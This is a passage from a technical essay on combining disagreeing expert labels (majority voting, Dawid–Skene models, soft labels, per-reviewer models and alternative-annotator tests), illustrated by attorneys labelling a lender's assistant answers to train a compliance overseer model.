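Two reviewers are too few for the method to work from their votes alone. Their yes-or-no votes form four patterns, which provide only three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns: the share of violations and two error rates for each reviewer. Three reviewers provide seven proportions for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate the model but not to test its assumptions. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to only two language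 models, which had classified code comments. It set the starting values from 400 human labels and assumed that the models were usually right. With two classifiers, the results depend heavily on that outside information.

### When the lone dissenter is right

The method fails badly when most reviewers miss the same kind of violation. Suppose three attorneys review 1,000 answers. A and B never notice a missing early-repayment charge, and C always does. All three flag the 50 answers that contain other violations and clear the 900 lawful ones. Only C flags the 50 that omit an early-repayment charge, so only C labels every answer correctly.

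For simplicity, the model starts from the majority labels, which include only the first 50 violations. On those labels, A and B look perfect, while C appears to have wrongly flagged 50 of 950 lawful answers, so C's estimated specificity is 94.7%. In the next step, the model assigns zero probability of a violation to each answer that only C flagged, because A and B supposedly never miss one. Further steps change nothing. The final labels match the majority's, but the model now treats them as certain, and its estimated error rates rank C, the best attorney, last.

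This happens because the model treats reviewers' errors as independent. If A and B each missed half of all violations independently, they would often miss different ones. Here they miss exactly the same ones, and under the model that overlap is much more probable if those answers were lawful and C was wrong.

The lender can prevent this mistake by carefully checking a random sample that includes early-repayment cases, measuring the attorneys' error rates there, and keeping those rates fixed in the calculation. Using the sample only to choose a starting point is less safe. In this example, the calculation would stay at the correct solution if it started there, but software that tries several starting points and keeps the best fit would still choose the wrong one.

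*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) argues that majority voting is robust when the Dawid–Skene model's assumptions are wrong, whereas the Dawid–Skene estimate is sensitive to them. Klie and colleagues cite research in which statistical aggregation produced better labels than voting, but they also call majority voting a strong baseline, and one dataset paper in their survey reports trying both and preferring majority voting. Dawid and Skene's method is poorly suited to three attorneys with the same training. It is more useful when many reviewers of varying quality each label part of a large set.

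### Strict, lenient and outlying reviewers

For yes-or-no labels, Dawid and Skene's method already makes some allowance for severity. A strict attorney has a high sensitivity and a low specificity, which makes each flag count for less. For ratings, a team can correct severity directly. If everyone rates every case, a reviewer's severity is the average gap between that reviewer's ratings and the panel's mean:

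$$\hat{\rho}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \left(Y_{ij} - \bar{Y}_j\right)$$

The corrected rating is $Y_{ij} - \hat{\rho}_i$. If an attorney rates compliance 0.9 points below the panel on average, their rating of 2 becomes 2.9.

With a fixed panel, this correction leaves every case's mean rating unchanged, because the panel's severities add up to zero. It can still change medians and votes. It matters much more when different attorneys rate different cases. Suppose one panel of three includes an attorney who rates 0.9 points low and another includes one who rates 0.6 points high, roughly like the two outlying reviewers in *AIReg-Bench*. Two equally compliant documents would then differ by half a point in their mean ratings, only because of who read them. With rotating panels, the team has to estimate all the severities together in a regression. It should also assign cases at random, since an attorney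 who happens to receive the worst documents will otherwise look strict.

The correction moves everyone towards the panel's average, which may be too lenient. It also assumes that a reviewer is equally strict about everything, but the lawyers in Roegiest and McNulty's study were not.

Some teams remove outlying reviewers. Klie and colleagues found that 13% of papers with human annotation reported dropping some reviewers, and they describe distance from the majority as one way to choose whom to drop. *DAiSEE* (2016), which labels video clips for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, removed bad reviewers and also used Dawid and Skene's method. There is a good case for removing someone who clicks at random or has misunderstood the task, because their labels contain little information that a correction could recover.

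But a reviewer who often disagrees with the majority may be careless or may be noticing what the others miss. In the early-repayment example, C disagrees with the majority on 50 answers, and A and B never do. Dropping C would raise agreement to 100% and remove the only evidence of the 50 missed violations. The lender should instead mix in answers whose correct labels it already knows, including some that test unusual clauses, and set the pass mark before it sees anyone's results. If an attorney fails, someone else should redo that attorney's labels, because two reviewers can't break a tie.

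### How many votes make a violation

"More than half" is only one possible threshold. Suppose three attorneys with independent mistakes each catch 80% of violations and clear 90% of lawful answers. In a batch of 1,000 answers with 100 violations, the threshold has these effects:

| Votes needed to label an answer a violation | Violations correctly labelled, out of 100 | Lawful answers labelled violations, out of 900 |
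|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 244 |
| Two | 90 | 25 |
| Three | 51 | 1 |

In one real audit, the results depended heavily on the voting rule. Brackin (2026), in *Privacy Washing*, looked for promises in companies' privacy policies that other statements in the same policy contradicted. For example, a policy might promise not to sell personal data but also describe sharing it with advertisers. Both statements may be defensible on their own but misleading together, so the judgment resembles the lender's. Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged 293 pairs of statements from policies collected in 2026. A majority of the models labeled 32 pairs at 15 companies as contradictions, while all three agreed on 12 pairs at 8 companies. The published voting rates imply that about 60 pairs received at least one vote, so a one-vote rule would have nearly doubled the majority's count.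 In a set of policies from 2015, a majority vote found 79 contradictions and a unanimous vote found 49.

The choice of judges also affected the totals. Google's model found a contradiction in 6.5% of the 2026 pairs, compared with 13.0% for Anthropic's and 16.4% for OpenAI's. Almost half of the contradictions found by a majority were 2–1 decisions against Google's model. Under a unanimity rule, a contradiction counts only if all three judges find it, so replacing Google's model could change the count considerably.

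Brackin did not validate the verdicts against human experts, so the audit cannot show which threshold is most accurate. A pilot with an earlier version of the system offers weak evidence that even the majority rule was too demanding. One human reviewer considered 45 of 71 flagged pairs genuine contradictions, but the panel of the same three models dismissed 57 of the 71.

When a team has a probability for each case, the costs of the two kinds of error determine the threshold. If missing a violation costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, the cheapest policy is to act when the probability of a violation exceeds

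$$\frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and the lender would let through the answer that the model gave a 6% probability. If a miss is twenty times as bad, the threshold falls just below 5%, and the lender would block that answer.

It is usually better to account for these costs when the overseer decides whether to block an answer than when the team sets the reference label. A one-vote rule for the labels trains the overseer to treat many lawful answers as violations. If the lender also sets a cautious blocking threshold, it counts the same costs twice. Keeping the individual votes lets the lender change the threshold later without asking the attorneys to relabel anything.

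### Choosing a voting rule and rescuing an informed minority

Epistemic voting is the branch of social choice theory that deals with finding a true answer. Bachmann and colleagues describe labelling as an epistemic voting problem and point out that the best voting rule depends on assumptions about the voters' errors. A simple majority is best if the attorneys are equally accurate, their mistakes are independent, violations and lawful answers are equally common, and both kinds of error are equally serious. If the attorneys differ in accuracy, each vote should have a weight of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where *p* is that attorney's accuracy. An attorney who is right 95% of the time then has a weight of 2.94 and can outvote two who are right 70% of the time, who have weights of 0.85 each. If the attorneys tend to make the same mistakes, neither rule is reliable.

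These weights conflict with anonymity, the principle that a voting rule should treat all voters alike. There is little reason to insist on anonymity if the label represents a fact or a court's likely ruling. But if the label is supposed to represent professional opinion, giving an attorney less weight for disagreeing with colleagues would misreport the opinion the lender set out to measure.

Majority vote and the weighted rules all use only the reviewers' answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, also ask each person to predict what share of the others will give each answer. Their rule chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer. In their best-known example, the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect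 most others to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect many others to make the mistake. "No" therefore receives more votes than the group predicted. Across their experiments, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority vote.

Suppose the lender asks 20 attorneys about the early-repayment answer. Twelve see no violation and predict, on average, that 10% of the panel will find one. The other eight notice the missing charge, realise it is easy to overlook, and predict that 25% will find a violation. The average prediction is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 25%, or 16%. The actual share is 40%, which is more than predicted, so "violation" is surprisingly popular and becomes the label, even though most of the attorneys saw none.

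The rule depends on the minority knowing something the majority doesn't, including how the majority is likely to answer, but an eccentric minority can produce the same pattern of votes and predictions. Suppose two of the 20 attorneys hold an odd theory of the law and correctly predict that only 10% will share it, while everyone else predicts 2%. The average prediction is 2.8%, so the odd theory wins because its actual share of the vote, 10%, is higher than predicted. When a dispute is well known and both sides can predict the split accurately, the actual and predicted votes will nearly match, and chance may decide the label.

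The rule also needs a reasonably large panel. With three attorneys, the share who find a violation can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, which is too coarse to compare with a predicted share. A lender with a panel that small could still ask for the predictions and use them to choose which cases to adjudicate. An attorney who dissents and expects to be outvoted may have seen something the others missed, and reading the written reason takes only a few minutes.

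## Training an overseer on the disagreement itself

Every voting rule produces one label per answer, so an overseer trained on those labels gets no information about which answers the attorneys disagreed on. The lender can instead train the overseer to predict the share of attorneys who found a violation, or to predict each attorney's verdict separately.

### Soft labels

A classifier gives each answer a probability *q* of being a violation. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which is high when the prediction fits the label badly. The usual loss is cross-entropy. If *p* is the share of attorneys who chose "violation", then

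$$L(q) = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

With a majority label of "violation", *p* is 1 and the loss is simply −ln *q*, which keeps falling as *q* approaches 1. With a soft label, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{dL}{dq} = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so the loss is lowest at *q* = *p*. The attorneys split two to one on the early-repayment answer, so the best prediction for it is 0.67.

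| Predicted probability of a violation | Loss with the majority label | Loss with a soft label of 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.54 |

The soft-label loss cannot fall below 0.64 here, because no single prediction fits both verdicts perfectly. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) separate this minimum from the rest of the loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which falls to zero when the prediction matches the share of reviewers who gave each verdict. They argue that when experts legitimately disagree, those shares are the correct target.

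The lender can train on soft labels with standard software by putting three copies of each answer in the training set, one with each attorney's label. The average loss over the copies is the same as the soft-label loss. The lender can also pick one of the three votes at random for each answer on every pass through the data. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that this has the same expected loss as soft labels. They compared the two methods on photographs that had each been classified by about 50 people. With all the votes, the results were almost identical. When they simulated having fewer votes per photograph, random picking reduced the loss on new photographs from 0.586 to 0.560 with 5 votes and from 0.579 to 0.549 with 10. They ran each comparison only five times and did not test three votes, but random picking takes no extra work, so a small panel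 could reasonably try it.

### One output per reviewer

A soft label records how many attorneys objected but not which ones. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, keep that information by giving the model a separate output for each reviewer. A shared language model first turns the text *x* into a list of numbers, *h*(*x*). Each reviewer *j* then has a small layer of their own, with weights $w_j$ and $b_j$, which turns those numbers into a probability that this reviewer would flag the text:

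$$q_j(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_j\cdot h(x)+b_j)}}$$

The loss sums the cross-entropy over only the reviewers who labelled the text. Each label trains one reviewer's layer and the shared part of the model, so the predictions for each reviewer also benefit from cases that reviewer never saw. For a new text, the model predicts every reviewer's verdict and takes a majority vote of them.

The lender could take a majority vote of the outputs or average them, and the results can differ. Suppose the outputs are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05. A majority vote gives "violation" because two of the three exceed one half, but the average is only 0.38. The average reflects that two attorneys are nearly undecided and the third is almost certain there is no violation. In the earlier example, in which only attorney C notices missing early-repayment charges, the model would learn to flag them in C's output, but a majority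 vote would overrule C again. The lender would have to look at the separate outputs to benefit.

Davani and colleagues tested the method on 27,665 social media posts from the Gab Hate Corpus. Eighteen reviewers had labelled the posts for hate speech, usually three to a post. The method's F1 score against the majority label was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. The gain came from fewer false alarms, which raised precision from 49.5% to 59.0%. The share of hateful posts found fell from 68.8% to 60.0%, so a lender worried about missed violations would be worse off with this method unless it also lowered the threshold for flagging.

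Training 18 separate models worked worse, with an F1 of 53.5, because some reviewers had labelled too few posts. The shared model had similar trouble on emotion labels from 82 reviewers. It beat majority-label training on only two of six emotions, and on four of six after Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 reviewers with more than 1,000 labels each. The score ranges largely overlapped in both cases. A panel model would therefore have to predict a new attorney's labels largely from colleagues' data if the attorney had labelled only a hundred examples, or leave that attorney out.

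Modeling individual reviewers also requires knowing who gave each label. In *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, Xu, Theune and Braun (2024) found that training on vote shares worked best on a hate speech dataset with anonymous reviewers, while models of individual reviewers did better on a dataset of abusive conversations with named reviewers. The second dataset was also much smaller, so anonymity may not explain the whole difference. Recording who gave each label takes the lender almost no effort and keeps both methods available.

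Once a model can predict individual reviewers' verdicts, its user can choose which reviewers to consult. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts the verdict of an explicitly chosen panel instead of the majority (Bazaid and Zubiaga, *What Majority Labels Hide*, 2026). The lender might ask for the likely verdict of its consumer-protection specialists and ignore its contract lawyers. This makes the choice of experts visible, but whoever picks the panel also sets the standard, and the lender benefits from a lenient standard. It should choose the panel before it sees how often each combination of attorneys would block its assistant.

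### How much the methods help

Soft labels did better in most early studies. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested them in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* on posts about COVID-19 vaccines and articles debunking COVID-19 disinformation. Soft labels raised macro-F1, the average F1 across categories, from 66.9 to 68.7 on the posts and from 65.2 to 67.7 on the articles. The test sets included only cases with confident labels and little or no disagreement, so the results don't show whether soft labels help on contested cases.

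Reviewers also rated their confidence in each label. With more training data, using these ratings raised macro-F1 by 1.9 to 2.9 points, compared with 0.6 to 2.1 points for switching from majority to soft labels. For a team with only three attorneys, asking each how sure they are may be an easy way to learn more from each vote.

Some large gains from soft labels come from comparison with a weak baseline. *Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a macro-F1 of 72.3 on the Gab posts with soft labels and 48.6 with majority labels. But the majority-label model had learned to flag almost nothing. It was right on 91.5% of posts, and a model that never flagged anything would have had almost the same accuracy and a macro-F1 of about 47.8. On abusive conversations, the same soft-label method lowered macro-F1 from 61.2 to 49.0 with one language model and raised it from 45.1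 to 57.7 with another.

Soft labels bring predictions closer to the spread of votes more consistently than they improve accuracy. Singh and colleagues compared them with majority labels on three datasets of sentence pairs, polite and impolite messages, and ambiguous photographs, which averaged between 6.7 and 100 votes per item. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and barely changed on the other two. Singh and colleagues say that KL divergence, which measures how far predictions are from the spread of votes, fell by 32% on average, but the reductions they published are 13%, 16% and 32%, an average of about 20%.

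Bazaid and Zubiaga studied contested cases separately from unanimous ones. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist. The reviewers disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga then trained two Arabic language models with majority labels, soft labels and one output per reviewer, and tested them on each dialect and on all three together.

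In none of 16 comparisons did either alternative clearly change how well the models predicted the majority label. On the separate dialects, the predicted share of "sexist" votes was off by an average of 25.4 percentage points with majority labels, 24.3 with soft labels and 23.5 with one output per reviewer. The last figure may be lower partly because of the output format, since three predicted verdicts can only give shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, the same shares that three real verdicts can give.

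Soft labels mostly made the models less certain about everything, a larger shift than these small differences show. This helped on contested comments, where predictions moved closer to the votes in seven of eight comparisons, and hurt on unanimous comments, where they moved further away in six.

The models were also poor at picking out contested comments. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, they ranked the contested one as more doubtful 58% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple model based on word frequencies scored 59% to 60%. Three votes are a noisy record of whether a comment is truly contested, so even an ideal model would fall short of 100%.

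Bazaid and Zubiaga also showed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra a few labelled examples and asked it to predict how many of the three reviewers would call a comment sexist. Its macro-F1 on all three dialects together was 0.809, compared with 0.799 when they asked for a plain yes or no, and at most 0.777 for the trained models. A lender could try asking a strong general model for a vote count before training its own. But GPT-5.6 Terra was usually no better than the word-frequency model at ranking comments by how much reviewers disagreed about them.

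Similar methods are now used in reward models, which score AI answers so that developers can train systems to produce higher-scoring ones. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models on soft labels from four preference datasets, and some of its models predict a spread of scores as well as an average. These two numbers are not always enough. For the credit-scoring excerpt rated 1, 5 and 5, a bell curve centred on the average would peak between the two opinions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that repeated human ratings often form separate clusters like this, so it predicts the whole distribution. Its predictions more often had several peaks when reviewers disagreed more. A developer with such a model could penalise answers that a minority of experts strongly reject, even when the average rating is high.

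### When the divided experts are the court

At the European Court of Human Rights, the experts who disagree are the judges who decide the case. A 4–3 vote establishes a violation just as a 7–0 vote does, so the majority label is correct by definition. The split shows how close the court came to deciding otherwise.

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, collected the judges' votes on 17,604 alleged violations, each pairing a case with an article of the human rights convention. Only about 7% had split votes. The researchers trained a legal language model to predict from the facts of a case whether the court had found a violation. They then tried soft labels based on the judges' votes and, separately, temperature scaling, which divides the original model's raw scores by a constant to make all its predictions less extreme.

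| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, unanimous votes | 69.3 | 67.3 | 69.3 |
| F1, split votes | 53.7 | 46.2 | 53.7 |
| Average gap from the judges' vote share, unanimous votes | 25.1 points | 24.7 points | 37.2 points |
| Average gap from the judges' vote share, split votes | 41.0 points | 40.7 points | 28.3 points |

Soft labels barely improved the match with the judges' votes and seem to have made the outcome predictions worse. The size of the drop is uncertain because the test set had only 112 split votes and the scores on them varied considerably between three training runs. The model also had little disagreement to learn from, since 93% of the votes were unanimous, which made the soft and majority labels identical, and many of the rest had a single dissenter.

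Temperature scaling brought the model's predictions much closer to the split votes without using any information about who had dissented. It lowered the model's confidence on every case, which made its predictions much worse on the unanimous ones. A lender that tests its overseer only on contested answers could mistake this general drop in confidence for an ability to predict where attorneys disagree.

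Later legal studies try to predict individual judges' decisions. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, used 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate, an area where judges have wide legal discretion. The best model trained on one judge's past rulings had an F1 score of 92.9%, compared with 82.6% for a model trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings from many judges. A judge who nearly always decides the same way is easy to predict, but Zambrano also found that the patterns did not transfer from one judge to another. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) also finds steady individual differences. When judges were compared in pairs, most predicted their own outcomes better than a colleague's 60% to 80% of the time.

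Knowing the judge helped less in a broader set of disputes. In *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026) predicted the outcomes of 13,937 UK Employment Tribunal decisions. Adding the judge's identity raised macro-F1 from 49.6 to 52.7 in a small model and from 57.2 to 60.1 in a much larger one. The gain depended on how the identity was added. Simply attaching it to the small model's text features lowered macro-F1 to 43.4. The facts came from the final judgments, where the judge may have described them in a way that supports the outcome, so some of the apparent effect could be writing style.

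Modelling named decision-makers can also be unlawful. Sójka and colleagues note that France prohibits statistical analysis of judges' identities for prediction. Zambrano replaced the judges' names with pseudonyms. A lender that models its own attorneys should at least tell them, since the model is a record of each one's habits.

### Acting on a predicted split

Suppose the overseer predicts that one attorney in three would find a violation in a new answer. A majority rule would let the answer through. If a missed violation is five times as bad as a false alarm, however, the threshold for blocking described earlier is 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6. At a probability of one third, letting the answer through has an expected loss of 5 × 1/3, or 1.67, and blocking it has an expected loss of 1 × 2/3, or 0.67, so a predicted objection from one attorney in three is enough to block it.

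This treats the share of attorneys who see a violation as the probability of one. That is reasonable if the case would go to one judge, picked at random from a group divided in the same way as the attorneys. But if it went to a panel of seven judges, each with an independent one-in-three chance of finding a violation, a majority would find one only 17% of the time, barely above the threshold. Real judges discuss cases, so the exact figure means little, but when only a minority of attorneys see a violation, their share can easily overstate the chance of losing in court. The lender can check the conversion wherever it has rulings to compare with its attorneys' votes.

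The overseer can refer a doubtful answer to a person instead of deciding itself. Suppose that person always decides correctly and that using their time is half as bad as a false alarm. The expected loss is then 5*p* for passing an answer, 1 − *p* for blocking it and 0.5 for referring it. The overseer minimizes this loss by passing answers with *p* below 10%, blocking those with *p* above 50% and referring the rest. An answer to which one attorney in three would object now goes to a person. If a referral were more than 5/6 as bad as a false alarm, the overseer would never refer anything.

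Davani and colleagues suggest choosing cases for manual review by the variance of the predicted reviewer verdicts, which runs from 0 when all agree to 0.25 when they split evenly. On the hate speech posts, the variance averaged 0.170 when the model's majority verdict was wrong and 0.049 when it was right. A few errors had almost no variance, so the lender would also have to review a sample of cases where the predicted verdicts mostly agree.

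Referring an answer to a person helps only if that person can settle the question. If the early-repayment answer went back to one of the three attorneys, the verdict would depend on which one was on duty. The answer should go to someone with authority over the question, and that person's ruling should become a label for later training.

### Few votes, careless votes and settled rules

Three votes say little about how attorneys in general would divide. If a share *p* of them would find a violation and the lender asks *n* at random, the standard error of the observed share is

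$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If two thirds of all attorneys would choose a given label, the share estimated from a panel of three has a standard error of 0.27. About a third of such panels would be unanimous, even though the profession is divided. Conversely, when 90% of attorneys agree, 27% of three-person panels still split. Asking twelve attorneys instead of three would halve the standard error to 0.14.

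Training reduces this problem because the overseer learns from many similar answers. If early-repayment charges come up in 200 of them, random variation between panels largely averages out, but it doesn't for a clause that appears only twice. If the same three attorneys label everything, the overseer learns how those three disagree, no matter how many answers they label.

Careless errors are harder to remove, because the training loss counts a slip the same as a considered opinion. Suppose each attorney wrongly flags 10% of plainly lawful answers at random. A well-trained overseer will give those answers a probability of about 10%, below the blocking threshold of 1/6. If the rate is 20%, the overseer will give them about 20% and block them all. Because a low threshold requires clean labels, the lender should check for slips, as described earlier, before it trains on the splits.

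In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, reviewers gave the expected answer on 98.3% of clear test comments and repeated their own earlier label 93.4% of the time. Two different reviewers disagreed on about 23% of comments, so reviewers contradicting themselves less than 7% of the time could explain less than a third of the disagreement. Much of the rest probably reflects steady differences in judgment. Soft labels are meant to capture those differences, but they cannot help with a violation that every reviewer overlooks.

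Some rules need a single answer. The lender must either send a reply or hold it back, and two customers who ask the same question about fees should get the same treatment. A threshold can turn a predicted share into that decision. But once the head of compliance has ruled that answers about fees must mention early-repayment charges, the lender should train on that ruling, because a soft label of two thirds would teach the overseer that the policy is still undecided.

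## Whether a model that matches the majority is better than the individual reviewers

Suppose the lender tests its finished overseer on answers that all three attorneys have labelled, and the overseer agrees with their majority verdict more often than any one attorney does. It is tempting to conclude that the overseer is better than the attorneys. The argument has three steps:

1. The majority verdict is closer to the truth than one attorney's verdict.
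2. The overseer agrees with the majority more than each attorney does.
3. So the overseer is closer to the truth than each attorney.

A model that matches the majority can be better than the individual reviewers. If three attorneys are each right on 80% of answers and make independent mistakes, their majority is right on 89.6%, by the Condorcet result, and so is an overseer that reproduces it. Training can produce this kind of improvement because a model that learns from thousands of labels averages out individual reviewers' mistakes. The classifier trained on contract attorneys' labels of the opioid documents overlapped with the expert slightly more than the attorneys did (0.361 against 0.322), though the difference may be due to chance.

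The first step fails when most of the attorneys make the same mistakes. But the conclusion can be false even when the first two steps are true. Suppose that, on 100 answers, attorneys A and B make the same ten mistakes. A and B also make eight mistakes each that nobody else makes, and C makes eleven that nobody else makes. The majority is then wrong on only ten answers, fewer than any attorney. Suppose also that the overseer matches the majority on all but seven answers, and that the majority is right on those seven. The overseer agrees with the majority more often than any attorney does, but it makes 17 mistakes, six more than C.

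| | Agrees with the majority | Is right |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney A | 92 | 82 |
| Attorney B | 92 | 82 |
| Attorney C | 79 | 89 |
| Majority | 100 | 90 |
| Overseer | 93 | 83 |

The majority is more accurate than any attorney, and the overseer matches the majority more often than any attorney does. But attorney C is right on six more answers than the overseer. C's agreement with the majority is low partly because the ten answers that only C got right count as disagreements. The overseer made the same mistake as the majority on all ten, which counted as agreement.

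### How the baseline decides the result

The second step depends on the method for measuring an attorney's agreement with the majority. If three reviewers and a model are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are independent, a fair comparison of the model with any one reviewer should give a tie.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A reviewer with a majority that includes that reviewer | 84% |
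| The model with the same majority | 74% |
| One reviewer with another | 68% |
| A reviewer with the other two, where those two agree | 76.5% |
| The model with the same two, where they agree | 76.5% |

A reviewer differs from the majority only when the other two both disagree with them, which happens on 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 16%, of cases. The reviewer's own vote counts toward the majority, but the model has no vote. The model's 74% agreement with the majority therefore looks poor next to the reviewers' 84%, and the model would have to be right on 93% of cases to match the majority as often as they do.

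The model's 74% agreement with the majority is not directly comparable to the 68% agreement between two reviewers, because a majority contains less error than a single reviewer and is therefore easier to match. A model that was right on only 73% of cases would still agree with the majority 68% of the time. For the same reason, the AIReg-Bench figures of 0.863 for the best model and 0.651 for the experts are not comparable.

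A leave-one-out comparison removes both distortions by scoring the model and one held-out reviewer against the same remaining reviewers. In a yes-or-no task with two remaining reviewers, only the cases where those two agree can separate the model from the held-out reviewer, because when they disagree, any answer matches exactly one of them. An agreeing pair is right 94.1% of the time here, so the model and the held-out reviewer each match it on 0.8 × 0.941 + 0.2 × 0.059, or 76.5%, of those cases.

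Comparing one automated grader with one human grader is also fair, and OpenAI did this in GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), where professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupations. The automated grader agreed with a human expert 66% of the time, slightly less than the 71% agreement between two human experts. In HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to check answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians, and it agreed with physicians' judgments better than the average physician did in five of the seven themes. Both results measure agreement with other experts, so they don't show whether the model or the expert was right when the two differed.

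In the example with attorneys A, B and C, C still scores lower than the overseer in a leave-one-out comparison. A and B agree on 84 of the 100 answers. C matches them on 63 of those (75%), and the overseer matches them on at least 77 (92%). The comparison is fair in that it uses the same reference for both, but that reference still contains the ten shared mistakes.

### The alternative annotator test

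The best-known version of the leave-one-out comparison comes from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They designed it to decide whether a model can take over labelling from people. For the lender, it would work like this:

1. Leave out one attorney. For each answer, work out what share of the remaining attorneys gave the same label as the overseer, and what share gave the same label as the left-out attorney. For ratings, use the distance from the remaining ratings instead.
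2. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of answers on which the overseer does at least as well as the left-out attorney, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the attorney does at least as well as the overseer. Ties count towards both.
3. Use a one-sided t-test to check whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper and quicker the model is.
4. Repeat this for each attorney, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of attorneys for whom the model passes step 3.

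The model passes overall if its winning rate is at least 0.5, which means winning against at least two of the three attorneys. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three reviewers and find that 50 to 100 cases are usually enough. As a rule of thumb, they set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, and use smaller values when the reviewers agree poorly.

Because of the allowance, a model can "win" against a reviewer it is worse than. Suppose three independent reviewers are each right with probability *p*, and the model is right with probability *q*. The remaining two reviewers are both right with probability *p*² and both wrong with probability (1 − *p*)². The left-out reviewer's greater accuracy helps in the first situation and hurts in the second, so on average

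$$\rho^h - \rho^f = \left[p^2-(1-p)^2\right](p-q) = (2p-1)(p-q)$$

With *p* at 0.8, this is 0.6 × (0.8 − *q*), which is below an allowance of 0.2 whenever *q* exceeds 0.47. A model that tossed a coin would therefore pass if tested on several thousand cases. With 100 cases, the margin is too narrow to detect, but it is strange that a test would accept a coin toss given more data. Two reviewers with this *p* agree on only 68% of cases, so Calderon and colleagues would presumably advise a smaller allowance. With an allowance of 0.1, *q* would have to exceed 0.63, which is still far below the reviewers' 0.8.

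Rare violations cause a worse problem. The three attorneys from the discussion of voting thresholds each catch 80% of violations and clear 90% of lawful answers. Suppose they review 1,000 answers, 100 of which are violations, and are compared with an "overseer" that clears everything. The overseer does worse than the left-out attorney when all three attorneys flag an answer, which happens about 52 times. It does better when only the left-out attorney flags an answer, which happens about 76 times. They tie on the rest. The overseer therefore beats each attorney on average without finding any violations, even with no allowance.

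Something close to this happened in Calderon and colleagues' own experiments. Experts rated the factual consistency of machine-written summaries from 1 to 5, and 89% of their ratings were 5. The small model Mistral-v3 gave similarly skewed ratings and had the highest advantage probability ($\rho^f$ averaged over the experts) on this question, 0.87 compared with about 0.45 for other models, but its correlation with the experts across all four qualities rated was only 0.12.

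Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that gives more weight to cases whose majority label is rare. When flagged and cleared answers carry equal weight overall, the overseer that clears everything fails. Where the other two attorneys both flag an answer, the left-out attorney agrees with them 71% of the time and the overseer never does. Where the other two both clear it, the overseer does better than the left-out attorney only 10% of the time. A lender with few violations should use this correction. When one label dominates, it should also be suspicious of any published report that a model passed without the correction.

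A newer test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem by using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. It takes panels of three human labels per case, replaces one label in each panel with the model's, and compares alpha before and after. The model passes if alpha reliably falls by less than a tenth of the panel's original disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha. For the three attorneys, alpha is 0.31, so the permitted drop is 0.07. Replacing one of them with an overseer that clears everything would lower alpha by 0.20, to 0.11, so that overseer would fail. The test also works when different people label different cases, so it suits a lender that rotates its attorneys.

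Both tests reward agreement with other people's labels. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no and other categorical labels, a model does best on their test by predicting the majority vote on every case. If the left-out reviewer voted with the majority, the model and the reviewer tie. If the reviewer dissented, the model matches more of the remaining labels, because the majority label had at least as many supporters as the reviewer's label, and leaving the reviewer out removes a supporter only from the latter. This holds even when the majority is wrong, because the proof relies only on agreement between labels.

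Calderon and colleagues treat whether a model outperforms people as a separate question. To answer it, they replace the remaining reviewers with correct answers from another source and set the allowance to zero. Even then, they recommend comparing the model with individuals rather than with their average. A model that scores 70 on an exam beats the average of three people who score 80, 80 and 20, but it beats only one of them.

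### Results in law and code review

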